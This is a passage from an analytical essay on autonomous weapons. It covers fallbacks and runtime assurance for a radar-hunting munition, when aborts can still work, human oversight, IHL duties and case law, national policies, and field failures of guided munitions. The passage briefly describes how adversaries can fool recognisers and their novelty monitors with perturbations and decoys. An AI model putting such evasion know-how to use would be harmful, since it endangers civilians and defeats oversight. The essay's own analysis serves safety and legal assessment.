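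Layers that use different physical evidence are more promising. The radar-hunting munition could require both a matching radio signal and a matching image, so a decoy would have to imitate both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another layer, which checks whether the features the model is known to rely on are present inside it and discards the answer if they are not. This could catch a confident answer based on the wrong part of the image, though it still depends on the model being checked.

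An enemy can attack the monitors as well as the recogniser. Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a recogniser give a wrong answer with high confidence, and a check for unusual brightness or blur may miss them. Scores such as energy and Mahalanobis distance are also calculated from the image, so an attacker can try to make an unfamiliar object score as familiar. The attacker can also make real radars look unfamiliar, so that the munition keeps raising alarms. Testers should therefore measure how often deliberate interference causes false alarms as well as missed ones, because a weapon that holds fire after every alarm would not attack those radars.

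## What the weapon should do when it leaves its domain

After a monitor raises an alarm, the weapon needs a fallback that is less dangerous than continuing the attack. The radar-hunting munition could hold fire, return, disarm, self-destruct or ask a human. Each option requires something the munition may not have, and each puts someone at risk.

| Fallback | What it needs | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|
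| Hold fire and keep circling | Fuel and working navigation | Forces relying on the attack; anyone below when the fuel runs out |
| Return | Fuel for the trip, working navigation and a safe place to land | People along the route; the ground crew who receive an armed munition |
| Disarm and come down | A fuze that can be made safe in flight; empty ground | Anyone it lands on; anyone who later finds the explosive |
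| Self-destruct | A reliable fuze; empty ground within range of the fragments | Anyone within that range |
| Ask a human | A data link, a free operator and time to wait | People near the target if the operator is wrong; forces who need a quick answer |

Suppose the munition flies at 100 km/h, carries fuel for an hour and starts 50 km from its square. It spends half an hour getting there and has half an hour to search. If dust sets off an alarm ten minutes into the search, the munition can fly only about 33 km more, which isn't far enough to get home. Planners would have to choose an empty spot nearer the square and store its position before launch. But their evidence that the spot is empty comes from an earlier picture, just like their evidence about the square.

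Disarming the munition leaves an explosive that a herder might find and a target-recognition system that the enemy might study. Self-destruction largely avoids both problems but scatters fragments. A sensible sequence would be for the munition to circle without attacking while it waits for an answer, then fly to the location stored in its memory and explode there. If it doesn't attack, the radar may still be working when the aircrews arrive for the raid.

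Holding fire is even riskier for an air-defence system. Suppose a battery protecting a base detects interference with its radar as an unidentified object approaches. If the object is a missile, an average of ten people will die if the battery holds fire. If it is a friendly aircraft, firing will kill its crew of two. Let q be the probability that the object is a missile, and assume that the interceptor always hits. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if 10q > 2(1 − q), or when q is above about 17%. If the object could be an airliner with 290 people aboard instead of the friendly aircraft, q has to exceed about 97%. The less harmful fallback therefore depends on what else is flying nearby. This calculation counts only expected deaths, and an attacker must still do everything feasible to verify the target.

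### Runtime assurance

Engineers can build a fallback into a machine's control software through runtime assurance. A complex controller that they can't fully verify runs the machine while its commands are safe, and a simpler backup controller takes over when they are not. In the best-known version, a 1990s design called Simplex, a monitor detects approaching danger and a switch selects which controller to use. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the usual form of Simplex, in which engineers certify the switch and the backup in advance.

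The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

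Separating the backup from the recogniser is useful in a weapon that uses machine learning because engineers don't have to verify the backup again whenever they retrain the recogniser. A check on time and position, for example, stays the same. But a novelty monitor that uses the recogniser's features may change with every new version, so testers would have to measure its errors again.

F3269, an ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, allows an aircraft several backups, such as one that avoids the ground and another that avoids no-fly zones. These backups can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, and so crosses its geofence while avoiding the ground. A munition in that position should at least disarm before it crosses the boundary, because the commander has not assessed what lies beyond it.

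For air defence, the backup has to keep doing part of the job. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of backup a reversionary controller, a simpler program that takes over the remaining tasks, perhaps less effectively. A battery could revert to a hand-written rule under which it engages only objects on a ballistic path towards the base. Such a rule would have spared the Tornado in 2003, but perhaps not the F/A-18, because Patriot was responding to a false ballistic missile track when it shot that aircraft down.

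Engineers must also decide when the weapon may resume its attack. An unlatched system gives control back as soon as the danger signal stops, while a latched one waits for a separate release, such as a human's approval. Suppose an unlatched munition uses the detector that wrongly accepts 30% of unfamiliar inputs, and it looks at the same decoy five times. If the results are independent, the chance that it accepts the decoy at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the first rejection latches, the chance stays at 30%. Successive looks at one object are not independent, so the actual increase would be smaller. However, latching would also make the munition permanently reject some real radars that it failed to recognise at first.

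### Why the last seconds are different

A backup controller works only if it takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses this term for a state from which the machine will stay within its limits once the backup takes over. Hobbs and colleagues give an example of a state that is not recoverable, in which a car travelling at 100 miles an hour is two feet from a wall and hasn't hit it yet, but it is too late to brake.

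A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 100 miles an hour (about 45 metres a second) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 125 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the car gets that close to the wall.

A car can stop and a fixed-wing drone can fly in safe circles, but a diving missile can only change where it hits. If it can accelerate sideways at a, it can move its point of impact by ½at² in t seconds. Suppose the radar-hunting munition dives at 100 metres per second, can accelerate sideways at 40 metres per second squared, and must land at least 200 metres from the target to spare the people there. It needs about 3.2 seconds, so it must turn away at least 316 metres before impact. With one second left, it can move the impact by only 20 metres.

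The camera's view is clearest after the munition can no longer avoid the target. At 100 metres the target appears about three times as large in each direction as at 316 metres, so the recogniser may identify a civilian vehicle too late. The munition could still disarm itself or explode early, if its fuze allows, but either could kill people close to the target. The approval should therefore state the last point at which an abort works, and testers should measure recognition at that distance, not at impact.

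Before the dive, the munition can stay in a recoverable state by circling, but only until its fuel runs low. It should begin the dive only after checking that it can still reach its stored empty spot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that such checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. In one of its case studies, neural network controllers kept a group of F-16s from colliding despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

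That result concerns collisions, which software can predict from positions and speeds. Software can't calculate whether a lorry is civilian in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex design whose monitor uses thresholds set through testing. If a novelty monitor accepts a decoy as familiar, the system never switches to the backup, however carefully engineers have verified that backup.

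### Asking a human

A human can help if they have information the weapon lacks, for example that a relief convoy has entered the square. If they see only the same unclear image, they may do no better than the recogniser.

An operator needs enough time to understand the alarm and a way to stop the weapon. Time is often short. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but the munition has about three seconds once it nears the last point at which it can turn away, so the ten seconds that a driver normally gets under the UN lane-keeping rules would be too long. The F-16 instructor recognised the danger immediately but could only talk to a pilot who was unconscious.

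Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is evidence against it. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado acted on an incorrect label. The accident shows that human approval can fail as a check on a classification, though it doesn't show how often operators make this mistake. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", without saying how. One option is to show operators the image and recent intelligence before the recogniser's answer, so that they form their own view first.

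False alarms can lead people to switch a safeguard off. In a study of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. Its designers therefore made it wait until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. They used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From this they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A novelty monitor that rejects 5% of familiar targets would be far more intrusive, and commanders might want to disable it too.

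The number of alerts that one operator can handle depends on how long each takes and how long the weapon can wait. Suppose an operator supervises 40 munitions and needs a minute for each alert, and each munition meets six objects an hour. If 11.5% of encounters trigger an alert, as on the first battlefield in the detector example, the operator gets about 28 alerts an hour and is busy less than half the time. If 44% do, as on the second battlefield, the operator gets about 106 an hour but can answer only 60. After half an hour, about 23 munitions are waiting.

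The operator's job is much harder if one event affects every munition. Suppose jamming triggers all 40 alarms at once, and each munition can circle for five minutes before it must leave. The operator can answer only five alarms in that time, leaving 35 unanswered. Eight operators could answer them all, but on a normal day they would share only two or three alerts every five minutes. Waymo had a similar backlog during the San Francisco power cut.

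An operator can answer some of these alarms with a single decision. An operator who learns that the whole square is being jammed can order all 40 munitions to abort at once. Approving all 40 strikes together would be unsafe, because the targets and the people near them differ. If the jamming also cuts the data link, more operators won't help, so referral to an operator always needs a second fallback that works without a human. The munition should not attack if it gets no answer, whereas Patriot's automatic mode attacks unless an operator stops it.

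### Treaties that require weapons to become harmless

States have accepted compulsory fallbacks for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed. In effect, these rules use time, place and a failed attack to define when a weapon has left its domain, without requiring the weapon to recognise anything.

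The convention was weak in other respects. States that lacked suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The rules applied only if every belligerent was a party, so they have never strictly applied in any war. They also don't cover modern mines that respond to a ship's magnetism or sound. A simple technical requirement can therefore fail if the treaty around it has large enough gaps.

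The CCW's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which covers land mines, added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for example by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically by letting a battery run down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

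The protocol shows that states can agree on a maximum failure rate, at least for a fallback. It also shows the value of two simple mechanisms. By the earlier rule of thumb, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of one in 1,000. If the mechanisms fail independently, testers could instead run about 30 trials of self-destruction and 300 of the battery, also without a failure. These would support limits of 10% and 1%, which multiply to one in 1,000, with somewhat less confidence. A loitering munition could likewise have a self-destruct timer and a fuze battery that runs down soon after the mission ends.

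The precedent has exceptions. The CCW protocol exempts hand-laid anti-personnel mines inside a marked, fenced and monitored area, and it let states delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, it requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Self-destruction limits only how long a mine stays dangerous. A 30-day timer doesn't protect a child who steps on the mine on the second day, and a timer wouldn't stop a munition from hitting the wrong lorry before time ran out.

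### Whether an automatic abort satisfies the duty to cancel

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The Protocol assigns the duty to verify targets to those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not assign the duty to cancel or suspend to anyone in particular. A weapon that aborts its own attack could therefore seem to satisfy this duty.

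Lawyers disagree about whether IHL requires a human to evaluate the lawfulness of an attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguish two readings. If IHL governs only effects, armed forces may use any combination of people and machines that avoids unlawful results. If it also requires human evaluation, avoiding unlawful results is not enough. Some military lawyers take a view close to the first, arguing that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but not that a human perform it. The ICRC takes the second view, holding that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out.

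IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, so a machine can't hold the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. But a person can use an automatic abort to carry out part of that duty, just as a commander can use a timer to end an attack at a set hour. This reasoning is convincing for conditions that the weapon can measure and testers have checked, such as leaving the square. It is much less convincing for civilian presence, because the duty arises when something "becomes apparent", and if the weapon is disconnected, there may be no one able to notice the civilians. A commander could then comply with the wording of Article 57(2)(b) because no warning reached them. The duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm should prevent this, since it favours a weapon the commander can recall, if one is available.

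An automatic abort also can't respond to facts known only at headquarters. The US Department of Defense requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed AI systems that show unintended behaviour, but if headquarters cancels the air raid, the munition may behave as intended even though there is no longer a reason to destroy the radar. The commander needs either a working link to stop the munition or a mission short enough that such a change is unlikely.

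Even a perfect abort would not be enough for some critics. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on attacks better than people do. A commander may call off a lawful attack, for instance out of mercy, but a weapon that aborts only at the limits of its domain would continue it.

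## Whether commanders must stay within the approved conditions

No treaty expressly says that a commander may use a weapon only in its approved domain. A restriction in an Article 36 review binds nobody in the field until someone turns it into an order. The duty might still follow from the rules on attacks. Suppose a legal review has cleared the radar-hunting munition for open desert, and a commander wants to send it over the outskirts of a town. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

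1. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
2. Nobody can do that without foreseeing the weapon's effects and being able to limit them.
3. Outside the approved domain, no evidence supports a forecast of those effects.
4. A commander who uses the weapon there has therefore not taken all feasible precautions.

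### The duty to choose the less harmful weapon

The duty to choose in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to compare the means available. It doesn't rule out any particular weapon, and a commander with only one suitable weapon has nothing to compare it with.

If another weapon is available, a lack of evidence about the munition can be reason enough to use the other one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crewed aircraft would cause an average of 0.3 civilian deaths in this attack, and that the munition causes 0.1 in the desert. Near the town, the munition might do just as well, or its recogniser might mistake lorries for radar vehicles, causing an average of two deaths. If r is the chance that it makes this mistake, the expected number of deaths is 0.1(1 − r) + 2r, or 0.1 + 1.9r. This exceeds the aircraft's 0.3 when r is above about 11%. The commander should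 therefore send the aircraft even if the munition would probably work, unless there is good reason to think the chance of failure is below that level.

The officer who launches the munition may have no aircraft to send. Bruun and colleagues report the American view that a commander with the authority to direct the necessary resources may be the one to decide whether a precaution is feasible. In that case, the duty to choose falls partly on a headquarters that may know even less about the munition's limits than the officer does.

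### The duty to foresee and limit effects

Article 57 doesn't contain the word "foresee". Bruun and colleagues say that compliance with the rules on attacks implies foresight. An objector can add that IHL doesn't demand certainty; artillery crews, for example, fire in gusty winds without knowing exactly where each shell will land.

A commander doesn't need certainty but does need some basis for a forecast. The proportionality rule concerns harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and an expectation about how a target-recognition system will perform in surroundings where it hasn't been tested is little more than a guess. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol calls for more information about a target even if doubt is slight, and for greater caution if the attacker can't see the target directly. The commentary doesn't bind states, but its advice fits the situation of someone launching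 a munition that will select its own target later.

States also disagree about when an attack begins. The United States considers that activating a weapon might not by itself be an attack, while some experts at the workshop held by Bruun and colleagues treated every shot as an attack. A commander who takes the US view might argue that the duty to foresee arises only when the weapon is about to strike. But if no human takes part at that point, activation is the last time anyone can carry out the duty.

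### Whether evidence stops at the approved limit

The claim that no evidence exists outside the approved domain is the weakest premise, because an approval can be narrower than the tests behind it. The launcher-hunting weapon in the earlier example performed well in tests at visibilities down to 2 km but was approved only above 3 km. A commander who uses it at 2.5 km exceeds the approval but still has test results to support the forecast. IHL gives a reason to keep mission limits inside the tested conditions (M ⊆ T), but only a national order requires them to stay inside the approved domain (M ⊆ C).

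Few commanders will see the test results or be able to judge how far they extend. The approval may be the only summary they have, so staying within its conditions is usually the only way to be reasonably confident that the evidence applies. A commander who wants to go further needs another sound basis for that confidence, such as advice from the engineers who ran the tests. IHL therefore implies a duty to have a sound basis, which an approval usually provides.

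### What Martić and Gotovina imply for numerical limits

No international court has ruled on an autonomous weapon used outside its tested conditions. The closest cases come from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people for crimes committed during the wars there in the 1990s.

Milan Martić led a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia. On 2 and 3 May 1995 his forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb on his orders, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The Orkan was unguided, had a range of about 50 km and scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. At maximum range it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction, and the crews fired it from close to that range. If a rocket were equally likely to burst anywhere within 1,000 metres of its target, an area of 314 hectares, its bomblets would have about a 0.6% chance of covering a given building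 there.

In 2007 the judges who tried Milan Martić for the shelling of Zagreb found that the rocket, given its characteristics and the firing range, could not hit specific targets and was an indiscriminate weapon in a densely populated city. They considered it irrelevant whether Zagreb contained military targets. In 2008 the appeal judges upheld his convictions for the shelling.

Martić shows that a weapon's measured performance in the conditions of use can help make an attack unlawful. Firing range was one of those conditions, and the judgment doesn't imply that the Orkan rocket would be indiscriminate at short range against troops in open country. But the Orkan's error was large and known, whereas a recogniser's error outside its tested conditions may be small or large. Martić is therefore stronger authority against using a weapon where tests have shown it fails than against using it where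 nobody has tested it.

General Ante Gotovina commanded Croatian forces that shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The trial judges treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and took more distant impacts as evidence of an unlawful attack. They convicted him in 2011 and sentenced him to 24 years. In 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had neither explained it nor linked it to any evidence. They then acquitted him by three votes to two. One of the dissenting judges criticised the majority for not proposing another figure.

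A single figure is unreliable because a weapon's error can change with range. If a gun's typical error were 1% of its range, it would be 100 metres at 10 km and 300 metres at 30 km. A court applying a 200-metre standard would then excuse careless fire at 10 km and condemn careful fire at 30 km. Gotovina therefore counts against numerical limits that aren't derived from evidence about the weapon and its conditions, but it doesn't rule out numerical limits altogether. A visibility limit based on trials of one recogniser would meet that objection much better than a rule that every autonomous weapon must be 99% accurate. Even if a limit were well founded, a strike outside it would not always be unlawful, because the other facts of the attack would still matter.

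### Three kinds of breach

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon outside its approved domain might break a national order, cause the state to violate IHL, or commit a crime. One act can do all three, but a separate legal test applies to each.

| Consequence | Who answers for it | What that person must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a national order | The commander, under military law | Varies between states and types of order |
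| Violation of IHL | The state | No separate mental element, but the rules depend on what attackers could expect and what was feasible |
| War crime | An individual | Usually intent and knowledge; for a superior whose forces commit crimes, "knew or should have known" |

A commander could violate a national order without harming any civilians, for example by using the launcher-hunting weapon at 2.5 km over empty farmland. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, people can be guilty of violating a lawful general order even if they didn't know about it. Only senior authorities can issue general orders. For other orders, the prosecution must prove that the accused knew of the order. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to contravene standing orders only if the person knew of the order or could reasonably be expected to know of it. The choice of who turns an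 approval into an order therefore affects who can be punished for ignoring it.

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. But according to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts broadly agree that an unintended incident doesn't violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction or mistake and the party had taken sufficient care. The exact standard of care is unsettled. A record that the commander stayed within a well-tested domain would be good evidence of care. If the commander had left it without asking anyone, the state would find it much harder to describe the result as an accident.

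Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, doesn't list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. Prosecutors would have to prove, for instance, that the commander intentionally directed an attack at civilians, or launched one knowing that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. Under Article 30, knowledge of a result means awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness. A commander who knowingly risked using an untested recogniser would probably escape conviction. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, however, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges accepted that recklessness could make an attack on civilians wilful.

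Article 28 of the Rome Statute may not fill the gap. It makes military commanders responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. But it applies only if the forces commit a crime. A munition can't commit one, and if the operator who launched it lacked the necessary intent, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

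Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I are broader, because they cover breaches of the Protocol as well as crimes. Under Article 86, superiors can face penal or disciplinary responsibility if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a breach, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches, and to ensure that their subordinates know their obligations. A brigade commander who reads repeated reports of munitions being used in suburbs for which they were not tested would have to find out whether those attacks were lawful.

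Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose software that would check the mission plan before each act and block any act outside it. They list the legal exposure if an autonomous system engages a target outside "the parameters approved for the mission", including breach of distinction and proportionality, state responsibility and the responsibility of a commander who failed to prevent the breach. Any of these could result, but none follows automatically. For example, a munition that strikes a lawful radar target one minute after its mission should have ended has broken the plan but perhaps no law.

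### A commander who never learned of the limit

Suppose a munition is approved only for use over open desert, but this limit appears only in a secret annex that the commander never received. The commander sends the munition over a town, and it kills a family. A British court-martial could not convict the commander of contravening a standing order, because the commander could not reasonably have known about the annex. An American court-martial might still convict if the limit was in a general order.

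Under IHL, ignorance is at most a partial excuse for the commander. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them, which can include answers to obvious questions they didn't ask. Anyone who receives a weapon that selects its own targets should at least ask where it works. If the commander did ask and headquarters gave the wrong answer, headquarters is at fault, but the state is still responsible for both. Otherwise, a state could avoid responsibility by keeping its commanders uninformed. Criminal liability is very unlikely without knowledge, so the family's death could be a violation for which no individual goes to prison.

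### An emergency in which the alternative is worse

Now suppose the only alternative to the munition is an artillery barrage that would kill five civilians on average. By the earlier formula, the munition would cause two deaths on average even if its recogniser were certain to fail, so it is less harmful whatever the value of r. The duty to choose the less harmful means then favours using the munition outside its approved domain.

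The commander can make this comparison only if the figure of two is sound. That figure might come from the size of the warhead, the number of munitions and the number of people nearby, but not from tests of the recogniser. These factors can bound the harm even if the choice of target is unpredictable, though a single full bus would make the estimate too low. Even if the munition would kill fewer people than artillery, using it near the town could still be unlawful on the ICRC's strict reading of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the artillery attack would also be unlawful, for example because five deaths would be excessive, the commander must call off the attack.

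Even when a real emergency makes leaving the domain defensible under IHL, the commander may still be breaking a national order. Quick temporary approvals would reduce this conflict. The US Department of Defense has created a similar process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo signed on 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. It allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals if testing points to low or manageable risk, and sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once reviewers have the information they need. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

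The memo doesn't change the rules on using counter-drone systems, and it still ties interim approvals to test results. But an interim approval can widen only the approved domain, not the conditions in which the system was tested. The memo also requires approvers to reuse another service's test results and clearances for commanders who face the same threat. A drone over a remote desert base is arguably the same threat as that drone over a city, but a missed shot or falling debris would endanger far more people in the city.

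### An unlawful attack inside the domain

A commander can also stay within every limit and still break the law. Suppose the munition would fly over empty desert in clear weather and the radar is of an approved type, but its crew have radioed their surrender to headquarters. A commander who knows this and launches the munition to kill them violates IHL and probably commits a war crime. The domain doesn't cover radio messages, and the munition can't interpret them.

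Staying inside the domain is not a defence to an attack that the commander knows is unlawful. No reviewer can assess in advance every attack a commander might later order. The approval can, however, support the commander by showing that they had good reason to expect the recogniser to work.

### What American, British and Australian policies require commanders to know

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon to follow the weapon's safety rules as well as the law of war, so a domain written into those rules would bind American commanders. The directive also requires training and doctrine that help commanders and operators understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, but it doesn't require anyone to give commanders a list of tested conditions.

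That text may no longer be current. President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked what would mitigate them if the rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September. As of November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of whether the update had happened.

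The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach relevant staff about AI's capabilities and limitations. It holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but that clause doesn't cover the law of war. The memorandum's definitions are more relevant to operating domains. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". The White House wants AI to be designed for both. Designers can reasonably aim for robustness, but a commander who hears that a weapon is robust might take this as permission to use it outside its domain, where only tests can show how well it performs.

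A revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon has not published the revision, which calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

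Britain comes closest to an express duty to inform. Its directive JSP 936 requires staff to explain the operating context to operators and risk owners. A commander who authorises a strike may be neither, so the directive doesn't clearly guarantee that the commander will receive this information.

Australian policy leaves a similar gap. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an "Accountable Officer" answerable for each AI capability throughout its life. This officer must document and accept the capability's risks, limitations and controls, and inform the next Accountable Officer of them before handing over. But the policy's examples of such officers are capability managers, sponsors and design authorities. The policy requires training and support "commensurate with the risk" for the people who use the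 system, but does not specify what they must learn.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, criticises the policy for setting out principles without defining an operational standard. The article is about AI that recommends targets, not autonomous weapons. In its scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model, which has a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander has to ask a legal officer whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The criticism is fair, and it applies even more strongly to autonomous weapons, because the commander won't see each target before the strike.

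The article suggests several procedures that units could try. In one, an operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and a warning about the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. The commander can't tell from these items whether the model has been tested in conditions like those at the target. Even a confidence score of 0.94 doesn't establish that it has, as the US Air Force's overconfident program showed.

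Bruun and colleagues consulted workshop experts, whose list is closer to an operational standard. Besides the environmental factors and the risk of misidentification, the experts thought a user should know which people or objects the weapon could strike during its mission, what influences whether and when it strikes, how and when the user can intervene, and any other facts that affect whether the attack is lawful. For the radar-hunting munition, this information could fit on one page, with the tested range for each condition beside the current forecast. A commander could then see before launch that the munition was tested in visibility above 3 km and that the forecast is 2 km.

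## Whether an adaptive enemy makes the bounds illusory

A page of tested ranges is useful to a commander only while actual conditions roughly match those the testers used. Critics can argue that no competent enemy will allow this. Their objection runs as follows:

1. A bound protects civilians only if the weapon stays in tested conditions or someone notices that it has left them.
2. An enemy looks for conditions that the tests missed, and creates them.
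3. Monitors will not reliably notice.
4. Armies under pressure will widen the bound or ignore it.
5. The bound therefore gives false assurance.

The evidence supports much of this objection, but its first premise is wrong about bounds that work even when the recogniser fails. The objection therefore defeats only some kinds of bound.

### Two weapons that did worse in war than in tests

The M85 bomblet, which has a mechanical fuze, and the Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite to coordinates that people have chosen, both have well-documented failures. Neither uses machine learning to recognise targets, so these failures can show how well test results predict performance in war, but not how a learned recogniser responds to a new decoy.

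An artillery shell scatters 49 M85 bomblets over its target. Each should explode on impact, and a self-destruct mechanism should destroy any that don't. According to Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, producers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1%, and this persuaded Norway and many other countries to buy the M85. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. King, Dullum and Østern examined sites in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in 2006, for *M85* (2007). At the three sites with enough evidence for a firm figure, 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the bomblets were duds.

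Clearance teams had reported these sites because they contained duds, so the three rates may be higher than the average for Lebanon. But the study left out shells that failed to open properly, which accounted for 43 more duds at one site. Norwegian People's Aid, which opposes cluster munitions, published the study, though one of its three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment.

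Norway's own large, careful trials in 2006 produced 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets, or 1.11%. But the bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times. It failed nine times, or about 26%. On ground so soft that 30% of bomblets didn't explode on impact, that failure rate would leave nearly 8% as duds. Norwegian guns also couldn't fire the strongest propellant charge, which Israeli and British guns could. Stronger charges spin the bomblets faster, and in the trials the dud rate was higher when bomblets spun faster.

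No enemy caused any of this. The ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard and lightly vegetated, so soft ground can't explain the whole gap. An official using a checklist of ground, plants and weather would probably have judged that Lebanon fell within the tested conditions. A domain can therefore fail because nobody listed the condition that mattered. Norway's government had gone further in 2004, when it announced a 1% limit on duds in any climate or terrain, though no trial on a gravel range could show that a weapon met that limit everywhere.

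Excalibur did face an enemy who adapted. Patt (2024) told a US congressional subcommittee in *Too Critical to Fail* that it hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% after six weeks of Russian adaptation. He credits the figures to Jack Watling, an analyst at a British defence institute. The Washington Post reported a slower fall, from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over several months, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments it had obtained. Kyiv Post, citing a New York Times account of reports on nearly 3,000 shells, gives hit rates of 55% in January 2023 and 6% in August.

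The Ukrainian figures are better evidence than Patt's because they rest on direct observation of where shells landed. They support a similarly large drop, but over about seven months. The 6% figure is rough because Ukraine was firing far fewer shells by then and many landed unobserved. The assessments attribute the drop to jamming of satellite navigation. That was probably the main cause, but other Western guided shells, including some that don't use satellites, also became less effective, and the Post could not explain why.

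The same assessments cover JDAMs, the American satellite-guided bombs that Ukraine began dropping in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming was making some miss by 20 metres to 1.2 km. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, Russia stepped up its jamming, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July. Even so, the bombs hit more than 60% of the time for much of the year.

A smaller bomb, the GBU-39, hit nearly 90% of the time when aircraft dropped it. Ukraine had received it only in November 2023, so Russia had less than six months to respond before the last assessments. A version launched from the ground by rocket proved ineffective. An approval that named the bomb but not the launch method would have covered both versions.

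### Learned guidance in Ukraine

Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Both sides have worked on machine vision in response since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. An operator marks a target on the screen, the drone's software stores an image of it, and the drone keeps steering towards the target if the link fails. These drones could not tell targets apart by themselves when the report was published in mid-2025. Trench Art reports that such guidance reached short-range explosive quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

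These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person picks each target. Some newer systems come closer to being autonomous. Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and identify military equipment on the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). There have been dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025, according to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026).

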